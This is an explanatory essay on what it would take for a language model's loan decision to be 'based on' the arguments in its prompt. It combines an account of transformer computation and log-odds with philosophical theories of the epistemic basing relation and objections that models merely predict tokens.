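# When a Language Model's Decision Can Be Said to Be Based on Arguments

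## How text in the context becomes a decision

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or piece of a word that could come next. Organisations use these models to write and, increasingly, to make decisions. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) describes their growing role in sorting and resolving consumer complaints, and other researchers have given them loan, hiring and housing applications. The input text in such cases often contains considerations on both sides, and when the model picks an option, people tend to say that it weighed the arguments.

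We would say that a loan officer who reads an argument for each of two options and picks one decided because of the arguments. A language model given the same arguments converts them into vectors (long lists of numbers) and uses these to produce a token (a word or piece of a word). Did the model decide because of the arguments, or did the vectors merely produce a token? A bank that tells an applicant why a model approved or refused a loan needs to know what would make the stated reason true, and so does an auditor who checks the bank's letter.

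### An invented loan decision

In this invented example, a firm applies for a loan, and the bank's prompt asks a model to answer with one word, "approve" or "refuse". The prompt contains two arguments, an argument being one or more statements offered in support of a conclusion. The argument for approval is "it has a signed three-year supply contract, so its income is secure." The argument against is "it missed two payments last year, so it may miss more." The model gives "approve" a probability of 0.73 and "refuse" a probability of 0.27.

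Neither argument is complete. The first only connects a contract to secure income, and the prompt doesn't include the premise that secure income is a reason to lend.

### From text to activations

Before the network runs, a small program splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. "Contract" is probably one token, while a rarer word splits into several. The program also tokenizes spaces and other invisible characters, as *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) notes in discussing simulated choice experiments. The model's context is all the tokens it can use at a given moment: instructions, documents, conversation, and its own output so far.

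The model then looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the lookup as taking one row from a table that has a row for every vocabulary entry. A given token has the same row whatever the text is about, so its embedding contains nothing about this particular firm.

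The layers change that. A mid-sized model has several dozen of them, and at every token's position there is a running vector that starts out from the embedding. Each layer adds two updates to it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The vectors that result are activations, computed from the context rather than looked up.

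Attention moves information from one position to another. At position i, the model multiplies the running vector by a trained matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the vectors at positions 1 to i by two other trained matrices to get a "key" and a "value" for each. The query and each key give a score, which is their dot product divided by a constant. An operation known as softmax turns the scores s into positive shares that sum to one:

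aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), with m running from 1 to i

To compute the attention update, the model multiplies each value by its share, adds the results, and passes the sum through another trained matrix. With only two positions, scored 2 and 0, the shares would be 0.88 and 0.12. Every layer runs attention several times in parallel, with different matrices. In the loan prompt, attention could carry information from "firm" to the "it" in "it missed two payments". The shares are called "attention weights", which can mislead, because a large share does not show that an argument had much influence on the decision.

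Unlike attention, the feed-forward update uses only the vector at its own position, a difference that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) makes explicit. The model multiplies this vector by a trained matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies that by a second trained matrix.

Attention only reaches backwards, so if the prompt gives the argument for approval first, the activations at "contract" cannot depend on the missed payments, which come later in the text. The model can combine the two arguments only at positions after both, and the answer comes from the last of these. For this reason, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), an experiment with invented mortgage applications, studies the activations at the final position, where the applicant's name, income and credit score can all have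 left traces.

Ferrando and colleagues use "representation" and "activation" interchangeably, and many writers say "embedding" for both. Someone who objects that a model has "only embeddings" of the arguments may be thinking of the lookup table. The objection is right about the table, whose rows are the same for every applicant, but not about an activation late in the network, which can differ between a firm that has a contract and a firm that lost one.

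### From activations to a choice

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more trained matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Suppose the logit is 9 for "approve", 8 for "refuse", and much lower for every other token. The probability of "approve" is then about e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁸), or 0.73.

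The software then applies a rule to pick the token. If it always takes the most probable one, the firm gets its loan every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, about 27 runs in 100 end in refusal, even though the model computes the same thing about the arguments in every run. It is therefore safer to treat the decision as the model's selection among the options, measured by the probabilities it gives them, than to rely on a single printed word. The software adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

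Reading those probabilities takes some care. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except "A" for approval and "B" for denial. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of variants of each answer that differ in capitalization or a leading space, and checks that "high" and "low" together take up nearly all the probability (at least 0.98 in every run). Without such a check, a reported 0.73 could be 73% of a very small total probability. *Token Noise* warns that when a commercial interface lists only the top few tokens, an option missing from the list does not have probability zero.

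### Log-odds

Probabilities are an awkward scale for asking what difference an argument made, and researchers mostly convert them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). For the loan:

ln(0.73/0.27) = ln 2.70 ≈ 1.0

Log-odds of zero mean an even split, positive values favour approval and negative values favour refusal. When only two answers are possible, the log-odds equal the difference between their logits, here 9 − 8 = 1, because the softmax denominator cancels. Converting the probability to log-odds therefore recovers a quantity that the model computed in producing the probability.

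The choice between log-odds and probability matters most when the probability is near 0 or 1. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising the log-odds from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. Models often give probabilities near 0 or 1. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), an experiment on moral judgements, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 for 59 per cent of the test cases. The experimenters measured log-odds because shifts in probability would have been too small to see.

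Independent pieces of evidence also add up on the log-odds scale. By Bayes' rule, each piece multiplies the odds by some factor, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. This follows from probability theory, but whether the arguments in a prompt add up the same way inside a model is an empirical question.

### What the trained weights contribute

The arguments are in the context, but the decision also depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers in the trained matrices used at every step above. Training fixes these weights, and they determine what effect a given context has. *The Transformer Paradigm* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) describes how the model applies the fixed matrices to the current text to build further, temporary transformations, which then act on that same text.

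The same text can lead different models to different decisions. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate applications for a 10,000-dollar loan, with income, debts and credit score held constant. Describing the applicant as Black instead of White raised the rating in 14 of the models and lowered it in others, including Claude Sonnet 5. The average effect was small, about one point on a 100-point scale. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found far more disagreement when they sent twelve models requests that set two values against each other. At least one pair of models differed significantly in over 220,000 of 300,000 scenarios. They had built the requests to force a trade-off, so the rate for routine loan applications could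 be much lower.

Tripathy and Buckmann mention a more extreme case among results they do not report in full. Their main model, Google's Gemma 3, approved about 27 per cent of the mortgage applications, and approvals rose with the credit score. The version of Gemma 3 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions approved every application, whatever the credit risk. They guess that this happened because the letter "A", which stood for approval, is more common than "B" in the text the model learned from. If so, the applicants' details had no effect on its decisions. Yet the embeddings, attention, feed-forward layers and softmax all ran as described above. These steps run whether or not a decision is based on the arguments, so describing them is not enough to show whether it was.

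A model's weights can also supply a step that the text leaves out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified and manipulated an internal step that represents Texas, which the question does not name. The loan prompt similarly leaves out the step from secure income to approval. If the model does get from the contract to "approve", its weights have to supply that step, and another model's weights might supply a different one or none at all.

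Changing the text can make a large difference to a model's output even when the weights are fixed. Giunti and Garavaglia use a published Turing test in which people tried to tell GPT-4.5 from a human. People took the model for the human 72.8 per cent of the time when a 187-word prompt gave it a personality and a writing style, and 35.5 per cent of the time when a 21-word prompt told it to pass as human. Much smaller changes can also matter. Priest had complaints rewritten in different styles with an instruction to keep every fact, and two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money in 2.6 to 6.3 per cent of comparisons. The model computes on the exact tokens, so a paraphrase is a different context even when it makes the same argument.

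"It approved because of the contract" is a claim about one model with one context, and evidence from another model, or from a later version of that model, does not automatically apply to it. Even with the same weights and text, some systems give slightly different figures from run to run. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) ran every scoring job twice. On a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, the log-odds typically moved by 0.2 to 0.5 between identical runs. They hardly moved on models that use all their weights for every token. A shift of 0.5 would move the probability of approving the loan from 0.73 to 0.62 or 0.82, which is enough to hide a modest effect of the contract.

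### Arguments supplied and arguments written by the model

In the loan example, the bank put both arguments into the prompt and the model answered at once. Often the model writes its own arguments first. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers now train the most advanced models to produce a chain of thought, or reasoning in text, before the answer. Each token in the chain is added to the context, so later tokens depend on it just as they depend on the prompt.

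*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of a model assessing a request, written in either a casual or a formal style, for a loan of 73,937 dollars for a holiday. The model rejected the casual version, writing that the holiday was a "significant red flag" and a sign of poor priorities. It approved the formal version, writing that the applicant's financial strength "significantly outweighs" the concern. The applicant had supplied the purpose and the sum, but the model itself added the argument that the holiday showed poor priorities and the claim that financial strength outweighed this concern.

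An explanation should therefore make clear whose argument it cites. If the model writes "the contract outlasts the loan, so the risk is low" and then "approve", the decision may depend on that sentence, on the bank's sentence about the contract, or on something that neither sentence mentions. A reason that the model writes after "approve" cannot have helped to produce that token, because the model had already generated it, but the reason may still correctly describe what led to the decision.

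### What "because of the contract" would require

Several questions need answers before anyone says that the model approved the loan because of the contract. What does "because" mean here, beyond the fact that the contract was in the prompt? Can such a claim be true of a system made of vectors? Would the log-odds of 1.0 fall if the contract were missing or worthless, and stay the same if only the wording changed? How much did the contract count compared with the missed payments? Do the model's activations represent the point about secure income, and does the answer depend on that representation? If the model's output gives the contract as the reason, is that correct?

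## What it takes for a decision to be based on an argument

Suppose a loan officer reads about the firm's supply contract and sees that it makes the income secure, but approves the loan because the owner is an old friend. The officer had a good reason to approve the loan but did not approve it for that reason. Philosophers call the relation missing between that reason and the decision basing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason.

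Most of the literature concerns beliefs, because a justified belief seems to require basing. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) points out that people sometimes have good reasons for a belief but don't hold it for those reasons, and then the belief does not seem fully justified. Similarly, the sentence "we approved the loan because of the contract" in a bank's letter can be false even if the contract was in the prompt and was a good reason to lend.

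The word "because" is also confusing, since it can introduce two kinds of reason. In *What the Tortoise Should Do*, Miracchi Titus and Carter distinguish reasons that merely explain why someone has a belief from "operative" reasons, for which the person believes it. Tripathy and Buckmann guess that one model approved every mortgage because of how often the letter "A" occurs. If they are right, the letter's frequency explains the approvals but isn't a reason to approve any applicant.

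### Causal accounts and the Sylvia case

An obvious proposal is that a person bases a belief on a reason when the reason causes the belief. In Paul Moser's 1989 version, believing the reason Q and associating Q with P must causally sustain the belief that P (keep it in place) in a "nondeviant" way. The association requires the person to be aware that Q supports P, though not to put this awareness into words. In the loan case, Moser's account would require that the contract argument raise the log-odds of approval, and do so partly because the model registers the contract as support for approving.

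Moser's definition includes the word "nondeviant" to exclude cases like one from Alvin Plantinga. He suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him, so he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. The belief about Sylvia helped to cause the belief about his leg, but it isn't part of his evidence that his leg hurts. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Moser's definition excludes such chains but gives no way to recognise them.

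A language model could have a similar fault if its log-odds for "approve" rose whenever the word "secure" occurred, whatever the word described. Both "Its income is secure" and "its car park is secure" would raise them. If deleting the contract argument from the prompt lowered the log-odds from 1.0 to 0.2 (an invented figure, like the others for this loan), that sentence would have helped cause the approval, but only because it contained the word "secure". The drop would make it look as if the firm's having a contract had mattered, when it had not.

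McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, tries to exclude deviant causal chains without stipulating that they don't count. He starts from the idea that X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. An intervention is an idealised experiment that changes X and can affect Y only through X. X is a direct cause of Y if some change in X would still change Y with all other variables held fixed. X is an actual cause of Y if the value X actually had made a difference to what happened.

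He illustrates the difference with a fire in a room full of oxygen. Someone has planted an incendiary device, which fails, but a short circuit produces a spark that starts the fire. The short circuit is an actual cause, since there would have been no fire without it, but it is not a direct cause, because it can only act through the spark. The device is not an actual cause of this fire, but it is a direct cause in the sense that if there were no spark, the fire would depend on whether the device worked.

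On McCain's account, a person bases a belief on a set of reasons if and only if:

- each reason is a direct cause of the belief;
- each reason is an actual cause of the belief;
- the reasons are enough to produce the belief, so that the person would still have it if an experimenter set all its other direct causes to zero.

In Plantinga's case, seeing Sylvia causes the belief about the leg only through the spilled tea and the pain, so it is not a direct cause. The account therefore correctly implies that the belief is not based on seeing her.

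But if the dependence must be direct, McCain has to say that when Sally infers q from p, and then t from q, her belief in t depends on p without being based on it. Miracchi Titus and Carter object that in complicated reasoning people often believe things for reasons several steps back. The same difficulty would arise if a model wrote "the contract outlasts the loan, so the risk is low" before answering, and the contract affected the answer only through that sentence. By McCain's requirement, the approval would be based on the sentence and not on the contract. I can't see why a bank should make that distinction in its letter, and the applicant would hardly expect it to.

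Requiring a direct cause doesn't exclude the model that reacts to "secure" either, since nothing like the spilled tea comes between the word and the answer. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes a habitual depressive whose thought "I am having so much fun" directly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The depressive hasn't inferred the second thought from the first, however short the causal route between them.

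The choice of variables does help, and it depends on the purpose of the investigation. If a single variable represents whether the whole sentence is present, the sentence counts as a cause of the approval. An experimenter could instead use one variable for whether the firm has a contract and another for whether the word "secure" occurs, then keep the word and change the fact, as in "its supply contract has lapsed, but its car park is secure." In the imagined model, the log-odds would not change, so the contract would not be a cause. Anyone who claims that an argument made a difference therefore has to say what they varied.

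McCain's definition also covers cases where either of two reasons would be enough without the other. Suppose the prompt adds that a parent company guarantees the loan. The log-odds are 1.0 with the contract, the guarantee, or both, and −0.5 with neither. Deleting only one of them from the full prompt changes nothing, so a simple deletion test would imply that neither mattered. McCain lets the experimenter first set the other causes to any values that don't change the outcome. Removing the guarantee leaves the log-odds at 1.0, and then removing the contract lowers them to −0.5, so the contract is an actual cause. Removing them in the opposite order shows that the guarantee is one too.

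### The superstitious lawyer

Some philosophers think that a person can base a belief on a reason that doesn't cause it. In an example from Keith Lehrer, the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth because fortune-telling cards, in which he has absolute faith, indicate it. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that he recognises shows the client is innocent of that murder. But he wants so strongly to believe that the murderer of all eight victims has been found that the reasoning could not have convinced him without the cards. Lehrer thinks the reasoning can still give the lawyer knowledge. If that is right, and knowledge requires basing, the lawyer bases his belief on reasoning that did not cause it.

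Marshall Swain offered a counterfactual account to accommodate this, on which a reason can be a basis for a belief if it causes the belief or would have caused it in the right alternative situation. In the lawyer's case, that is a situation without the cards in which he still has both the reasoning and the belief. He must then lack the desire to believe the client guilty, because it would have blocked the belief. Without that desire, the reasoning would have caused the belief.

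Joseph Tolliver replied with the case of a physics student who measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period from that. Tolliver argued that if she had not measured the length but still had both beliefs, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length, since she knows how to calculate either from the other. Swain's definition would then count her belief about the period as a basis for her belief about the length, when in fact her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Swain might reply that the student would need a further inference to get from period to length, and that the alternative situation shouldn't include one.

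On causal accounts, by contrast, the lawyer's belief is not based on the reasoning. On McCain's conditions, for example, the reasoning is not an actual cause of the belief, because the lawyer would still have the belief without it as long as the cards were there, and would not have the belief without the cards. Alvin Goldman also found Lehrer's example unconvincing. When he clearly imagined the lawyer forming the belief solely because of the cards, it seemed wrong to him to say that the lawyer knew.

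Suppose the loan prompt also calls the firm a "priority client", and the model approves every priority client. When asked about the contract, the model correctly explains why secure income is a reason to lend. Without the label, however, it refuses the loan whether or not there is a contract. On Swain's account, the contract might still be a basis for the approval, but a letter citing it would mislead the firm into trying to keep its contract when it needs to keep its priority status. One can share Lehrer's intuition about what the lawyer knows and still not want a bank to cite a reason that had no effect, so the causal verdict is more useful for explaining decisions.

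### Taking a reason to be a good one

The lawyer at least recognises that the reasoning supports his belief. On doxastic accounts, this kind of attitude is enough for his belief to be based on the reasoning. On Tolliver's account, roughly, a person bases a belief on a reason when they believe both that the reason is evidence for the belief and that the belief became more likely to be true when they accepted the reason.

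Basing a belief on a reason does not seem to require believing that the reason is a good one. Young children seem to base beliefs on reasons before they have a concept of evidence, and adults may have reasons they are unaware of. Believing that a reason is good also does not seem to be enough. Suppose Ezekiel believes whatever his cult leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It would be strange to conclude that all his other beliefs are now based on his belief in God. Similarly, a model might repeat an instruction that supply contracts are a strong reason to lend, even though the instruction has no effect on which loans it approves.

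On Ru Ye's 2020 account, a person bases a belief on a reason when the reason causes the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. This rules out the Sylvia case, since Plantinga doesn't believe that seeing her is a sign that his leg hurts. In the loan case, the decision would be based on the contract only if the contract raised the log-odds of approval because the model represents it as support for approval. If an experimenter could remove only that representation, the contract should lose its effect.

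Keith Korcz holds that a belief can be based on a reason in either of two ways. The reason can cause the belief through a chain made up entirely of beliefs, other reasons and inferences, which rules out the spilled tea case. Or the person can regard it as a good reason, provided that the reason and the belief help to explain why the person regards it that way. Ezekiel does not qualify, because his view that the reason is good comes from the cult leader. Critics call the combination ad hoc. Korcz could answer that people take account of reasons in both ways, sometimes simply reacting to them and sometimes reflecting on them.

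John Turri holds that a belief is based on a reason if the reason's causing it manifests a cognitive trait, meaning a habit or disposition to form beliefs in certain circumstances, such as a habit of reasoning in a valid pattern. He doesn't require a belief that the reason supports the conclusion. Some of the steps from seeing Sylvia to the belief about the leg may manifest such traits, but the route as a whole does not. To meet the corresponding condition, the model's response to the contract must come from a disposition that also operates with other firms and other arguments. A stable tendency to react to the word "secure" would have to be excluded as the wrong sort of disposition, and Turri's definition alone may not exclude it.

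In Miracchi Titus and Carter's own counterexample, someone takes a drug because they believe it will make them a committed runner. The drug works through their own focus and determination, and it also makes them believe that running is the most important pastime for their health. Their belief about the drug caused their belief about running, and their traits played a part, but they did not infer the second belief from the first.

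Another proposal is that a person's reasons are whatever they would give if asked. If this held for models, a model's own answer would settle what its reasons were. Boghossian replies that a person's answer may be very good evidence of their reason, but giving it cannot make it true that the reason had the required effect.

### Carroll's regress

Boghossian thinks the depressive's thoughts are not an inference because the depressive does not take having fun to support the conclusion about suffering. He proposes the Taking Condition, under which a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it because of that. He does not claim that this solves the problem of deviant chains, since the taking must still cause the conclusion "in the right way".

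It is hard to say what it is to take premises to support a conclusion. If it is a further belief, this may lead to a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept another statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles now needs a statement D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end.

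The bank could run into the same problem with its prompt. It could add the missing premise that secure income is a reason to lend, and then a sentence stating that this premise and the contract together favour approval. Each addition may change the model's answer, but the model still has to get from the text to "approve", and no added sentence can replace that step. The point also applies to activations, because a vector that represents the contract as support has no influence unless later computation uses it.

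Boghossian considers treating the extra belief as background instead of as a premise. But a premise differs from a background belief in that the thinker bases the conclusion on it, and basing is what the account was supposed to explain. He prefers to understand taking as following a rule, which leads to another regress. To follow the rule "answer emails immediately", I have to recognise that an email has arrived and conclude that I must answer it, which is already an inference. He ends by treating rule-following as a basic notion that cannot be analysed further.

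Other philosophers would drop or weaken the condition. Wright (2012) thinks it should be dropped, partly because of a comparison between inference and rational action. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they get by inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, keep an implicit form of taking. A cognitive system meets this weaker condition if rules built into its architecture guide its transitions between representations. In a language model, the closest counterpart to these rules would probably be in the trained weights, since two models can share an architecture and respond to the same argument differently.

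Miracchi Titus and Carter think that both main approaches to basing fail. Accounts that describe basing as a neutral process, in terms of causes, counterfactuals or dispositions, do not exclude what Miracchi Titus and Carter call "widgets", which are mechanisms that produce the right belief without any appreciation of the reasons. Accounts that add a linking belief, rule or representation have to explain how the thinker uses it. If the addition works like a widget, the same problem remains, and if the thinker must appreciate it too, the regress starts again.

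They propose instead that basing a belief on something is using what one thinks in aiming to know. The appreciation is part of how a person carries out this activity, not a further attitude. They compare it to the gymnast Simone Biles crossing a balance beam. She responds to the feel of the beam and to shifts in her weight without needing to represent the requirements for staying on. This account avoids the regress, but it explains basing through notions such as competence and aiming at knowledge, which are difficult to apply to a language model. An auditor would still need to decide what behaviour or internal structure counts as using the contract.

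### From beliefs to decisions

These accounts are about beliefs. Boghossian explicitly sets practical reasoning aside, and Miracchi Titus and Carter hope in other work to extend their account to decisions. Several things change when we apply these accounts to the loan decision.

A reason for a belief bears on whether the belief is true, while a reason for a decision counts in favour of doing something, given some aim. The contract is evidence that the firm can repay, but it favours approval only if the bank wants its money back. A fund for firms that no ordinary bank would lend to might treat the same contract as a reason to refuse. A desire can be an ordinary reason to act, though it is usually a poor reason to believe that something is true. So a claim that the model treated the contract as support for approval should specify the aim, which might come from the prompt or from training.

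A model's decision is also over once it is made, while a person can keep a belief for years, so Moser's requirement that the reason sustain the belief has no obvious counterpart in a single answer. The closest equivalent is running the model again with a changed prompt. The same is true of the dispositional account that Bondy describes, on which a person bases a belief on a reason if they are disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason.

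The missed payments also affected the log-odds, presumably by lowering them, but the model approved the loan in spite of them. An argument is part of the basis for approval only if it pushes towards approval. Saying that the model "weighed" both arguments is a different claim, which requires each to have had an effect in its own direction. McCain's third condition also needs adjusting for decisions with arguments on both sides. Setting every other direct cause to zero would remove the missed payments too, and even a weak argument might then be enough for approval. It makes more sense to leave the opposing arguments in place.

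Philosophers also disagree about how much an agent must understand to act for a reason. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, discusses Butlin's view that some reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, already do so. These systems choose actions by representing what the actions would lead to and how valuable the results would be, so Butlin concludes that they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung uses "acting for reasons" for something more demanding, which might include representing one's reasons as reasons, reflecting on them, and endorsing or rejecting them. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without these abilities.

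### Four conditions on the loan model

If a computation can involve reasons at all, "the model approved because of the contract" could mean at least four things. The table orders them from weak to strong, and each includes those above it. An auditor can change the prompt to test whether the contract made a difference, whether its content mattered, and whether the decision tracks how well the contract supports approval. To find a representation of that support, the auditor must also look at the model's activations.

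A model can respond to content without tracking support. For example, it might approve any firm that has a signed contract, however the prompt words this, even when the customer is bankrupt or the contract ends next week. Most applicants would probably take the bank's letter to mean that a worthless contract would not have helped, so the letter suggests that the model tracks support. It is less clear that the letter should also imply that the model represents the contract as support, since several of these philosophers do not require that even of people. Miracchi Titus and Carter would not accept any of the four as a full account of basing.

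| Condition | What it requires of the loan model | A model that fails it | Closest accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument makes a difference | Removing the contract argument lowers the log-odds of approval, if necessary after removing reasons that back it up | Approves every "priority client" and ignores the rest of the prompt | Simple causal accounts |
| Its content makes a difference | The log-odds fall if the firm has no contract, and stay about the same if only the wording changes | Reacts to the word "secure", whatever it describes | McCain, with separate variables for content and wording |
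| The content has its effect through a process that generally tracks support | The contract counts for less when it is weaker evidence of repayment, and the model responds in a similar way to other good and bad arguments | Approves any firm with a signed contract, even a worthless one | Turri; Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum |
| The model represents the argument as support | The model represents the contract as a reason to approve, and the contract affects the answer because of this | Tracks support reliably but has no such representation | Moser; Ye; Boghossian |

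## Whether a description in tokens and vectors rules out one in reasons

All four conditions assume that a computation can involve reasons, which many people doubt. An engineer who has the loan model's weights and the exact tokens of the prompt can calculate the log-odds of 1.0 using multiplication, addition and a few standard functions. No number in the calculation is labelled "reason to lend", and the engineer doesn't need such a label. If the tokens and vectors already determine the output, reasons seem to have no further role in determining it.

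People who make this objection may mean that a system built to predict text is the wrong kind of thing to have reasons, that its words don't mean anything, or that meaning has no effect on what it does. Answering one of these claims may not answer the others.

### Systems that predict text

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes a language model as an implicit Markov kernel. A Markov kernel is a function that assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs. Here the input is the context x, up to some maximum length, and the output is the next token. In Højer's notation, the invented loan decision is κ("approve" | x) = 0.73. The kernel is implicit because the model's weights determine the probabilities, and no table lists them.

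Højer argues that when a model seems to reason, its kernel is reproducing regularities in the training text. Neither the architecture nor the training objective enforces logic, and models often violate it. He prefers to call the process "inference", which in statistics means generalising from data and doesn't suggest thinking.

Højer also proposes two ways to measure how closely a kernel follows logic. One is the distance between the output distributions before and after the context is changed in a way that preserves its logic. If rewording the loan prompt lowered the probability of "approve" from 0.73 to 0.70, the distance would be 0.03. The other is how far the probability of a conclusion falls short of 1 when the conclusion follows from the context by a rule such as modus ponens (from "if A then B" and "A", infer "B"). He thinks good scores would show only that the kernel is stable.

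The kernel description is accurate, but it would fit almost any system that answers questions. A loan officer whose decisions vary a little from day to day also gives each application some probability of approval. A program that proves theorems is a kernel too, with probabilities of 0 and 1. The description leaves out how a system computes the probabilities from the context, and a model can't do this by looking up past cases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 200 tokens. A small version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15,000 billion tokens, according to jacktlab's blog post *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*. For nearly every prompt, then, the weights must compute the probabilities from something more general than a record of past text. That could be a crude rule about the word "secure" or a process that tracks how well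 a contract supports approval. These would give different kernels, which Højer's measures could help distinguish.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) is more concerned with the words people use. Shanahan writes that asking a model who first walked on the Moon really means asking which words are likely to follow that text, given the statistics of human writing. He accepts "believes" and "knows" as shorthand, just as he accepts saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. But he thinks the words don't literally apply to a model on its own, because it can't check what it produces against anything outside the text. Nobody thinks an encyclopedia literally believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, even though it contains that information.

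Shanahan finds it harder to say whether models reason, since logic doesn't depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever the words mean. He would fully trust a model's arguments only if someone examined the model's internals and found a mechanism whose causal structure matched the logical steps. This test is demanding, but a model could pass it.

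*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) makes a more recent version of the objection. It argues that models have a "stochastic core" and only appear to reason abductively, that is, from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it. But the paper also contains a reason not to put much weight on "stochastic", because whether a process counts as random depends on what the description includes. If Jones wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss comes up heads, his clothes look random to anyone who doesn't know about the coin and fully predictable to anyone who does. In the loan model, any random draw comes after the model has computed the 0.73, so it has no bearing on whether the contract helped to produce that figure.

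Millière and Buckner think that many objections of this kind commit what they call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to infer that because developers pretrain a model to predict the next token, it only predicts tokens, and so can't do anything as sophisticated as reasoning. They think anyone who infers this overlooks later training, which optimises the model for other things, and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

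Shanahan had already considered the point about later training, and replied that training on human ratings only skews the model's distribution towards text that the raters approve of. The point about objectives is stronger. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but an account of the heart that mentioned only offspring would leave out that it pumps blood. Similarly, when Højer writes that a transformer, for all its complexity, is "nonetheless a model optimizing a loss-function", he describes how the model was produced, not what it computes once trained.

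But some of these critics' arguments don't depend on the fallacy. Højer's claim that models break logical rules is about trained models and has to be tested with experiments. Shanahan's point about access to the world also still holds. It matters less for the loan, because "the model approved because of the contract argument" means that the model responded to the application's statement about a contract, and would have responded in the same way if the statement were false. It doesn't imply that the model could check whether the contract exists.

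Even if a description in tokens and vectors doesn't rule out one in reasons, a model's decision may still not have been based on reasons. If Tripathy and Buckmann are right that one model approved every mortgage because "A" is a common letter, then "it was only predicting a likely token" correctly explains those approvals. The way to find that out is to study that model's answers.

### Whether the words mean anything

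In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she is talking about the equipment, but what she said still seems false. Her intention, rather than the most sensible interpretation, appears to determine what "bat" meant.

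They don't require Sita to think about conventions of English as she speaks. Her intention can be implicit, which on their account means that an internal representation with a certain content explains what she says. They give several reasons to deny that models have even implicit intentions. Tokenizers split text by frequency, not by units of meaning. A transformer could process protein sequences just as well, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for language. "Bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket.

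The claim about "bat" is true only of the embedding table, since the activation at "bat" can differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. If the entire context is the same, the activations are too, so "a bat is stuck in the window" on its own may not mean either the animal or the equipment in particular, but prompts usually contain more context. The other grounds also depend on what training produces. If researchers found one internal pattern for the animal and another for the equipment, and swapping them changed what the model wrote next, that would be evidence of an implicit intention on Hattangadi and Schoubye's own definition. They could still reply that both patterns concern only which tokens occur together, and then the dispute would be about what gives an internal state its content.

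Other philosophers deny that intentions are required. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Lucy, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from a web page that wrongly credits him with proving the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because the name already has a history of use that connects it to him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model's words could refer in the same way, since the text it learned from has such a history. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that inheriting a name requires an intention to keep using it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor.

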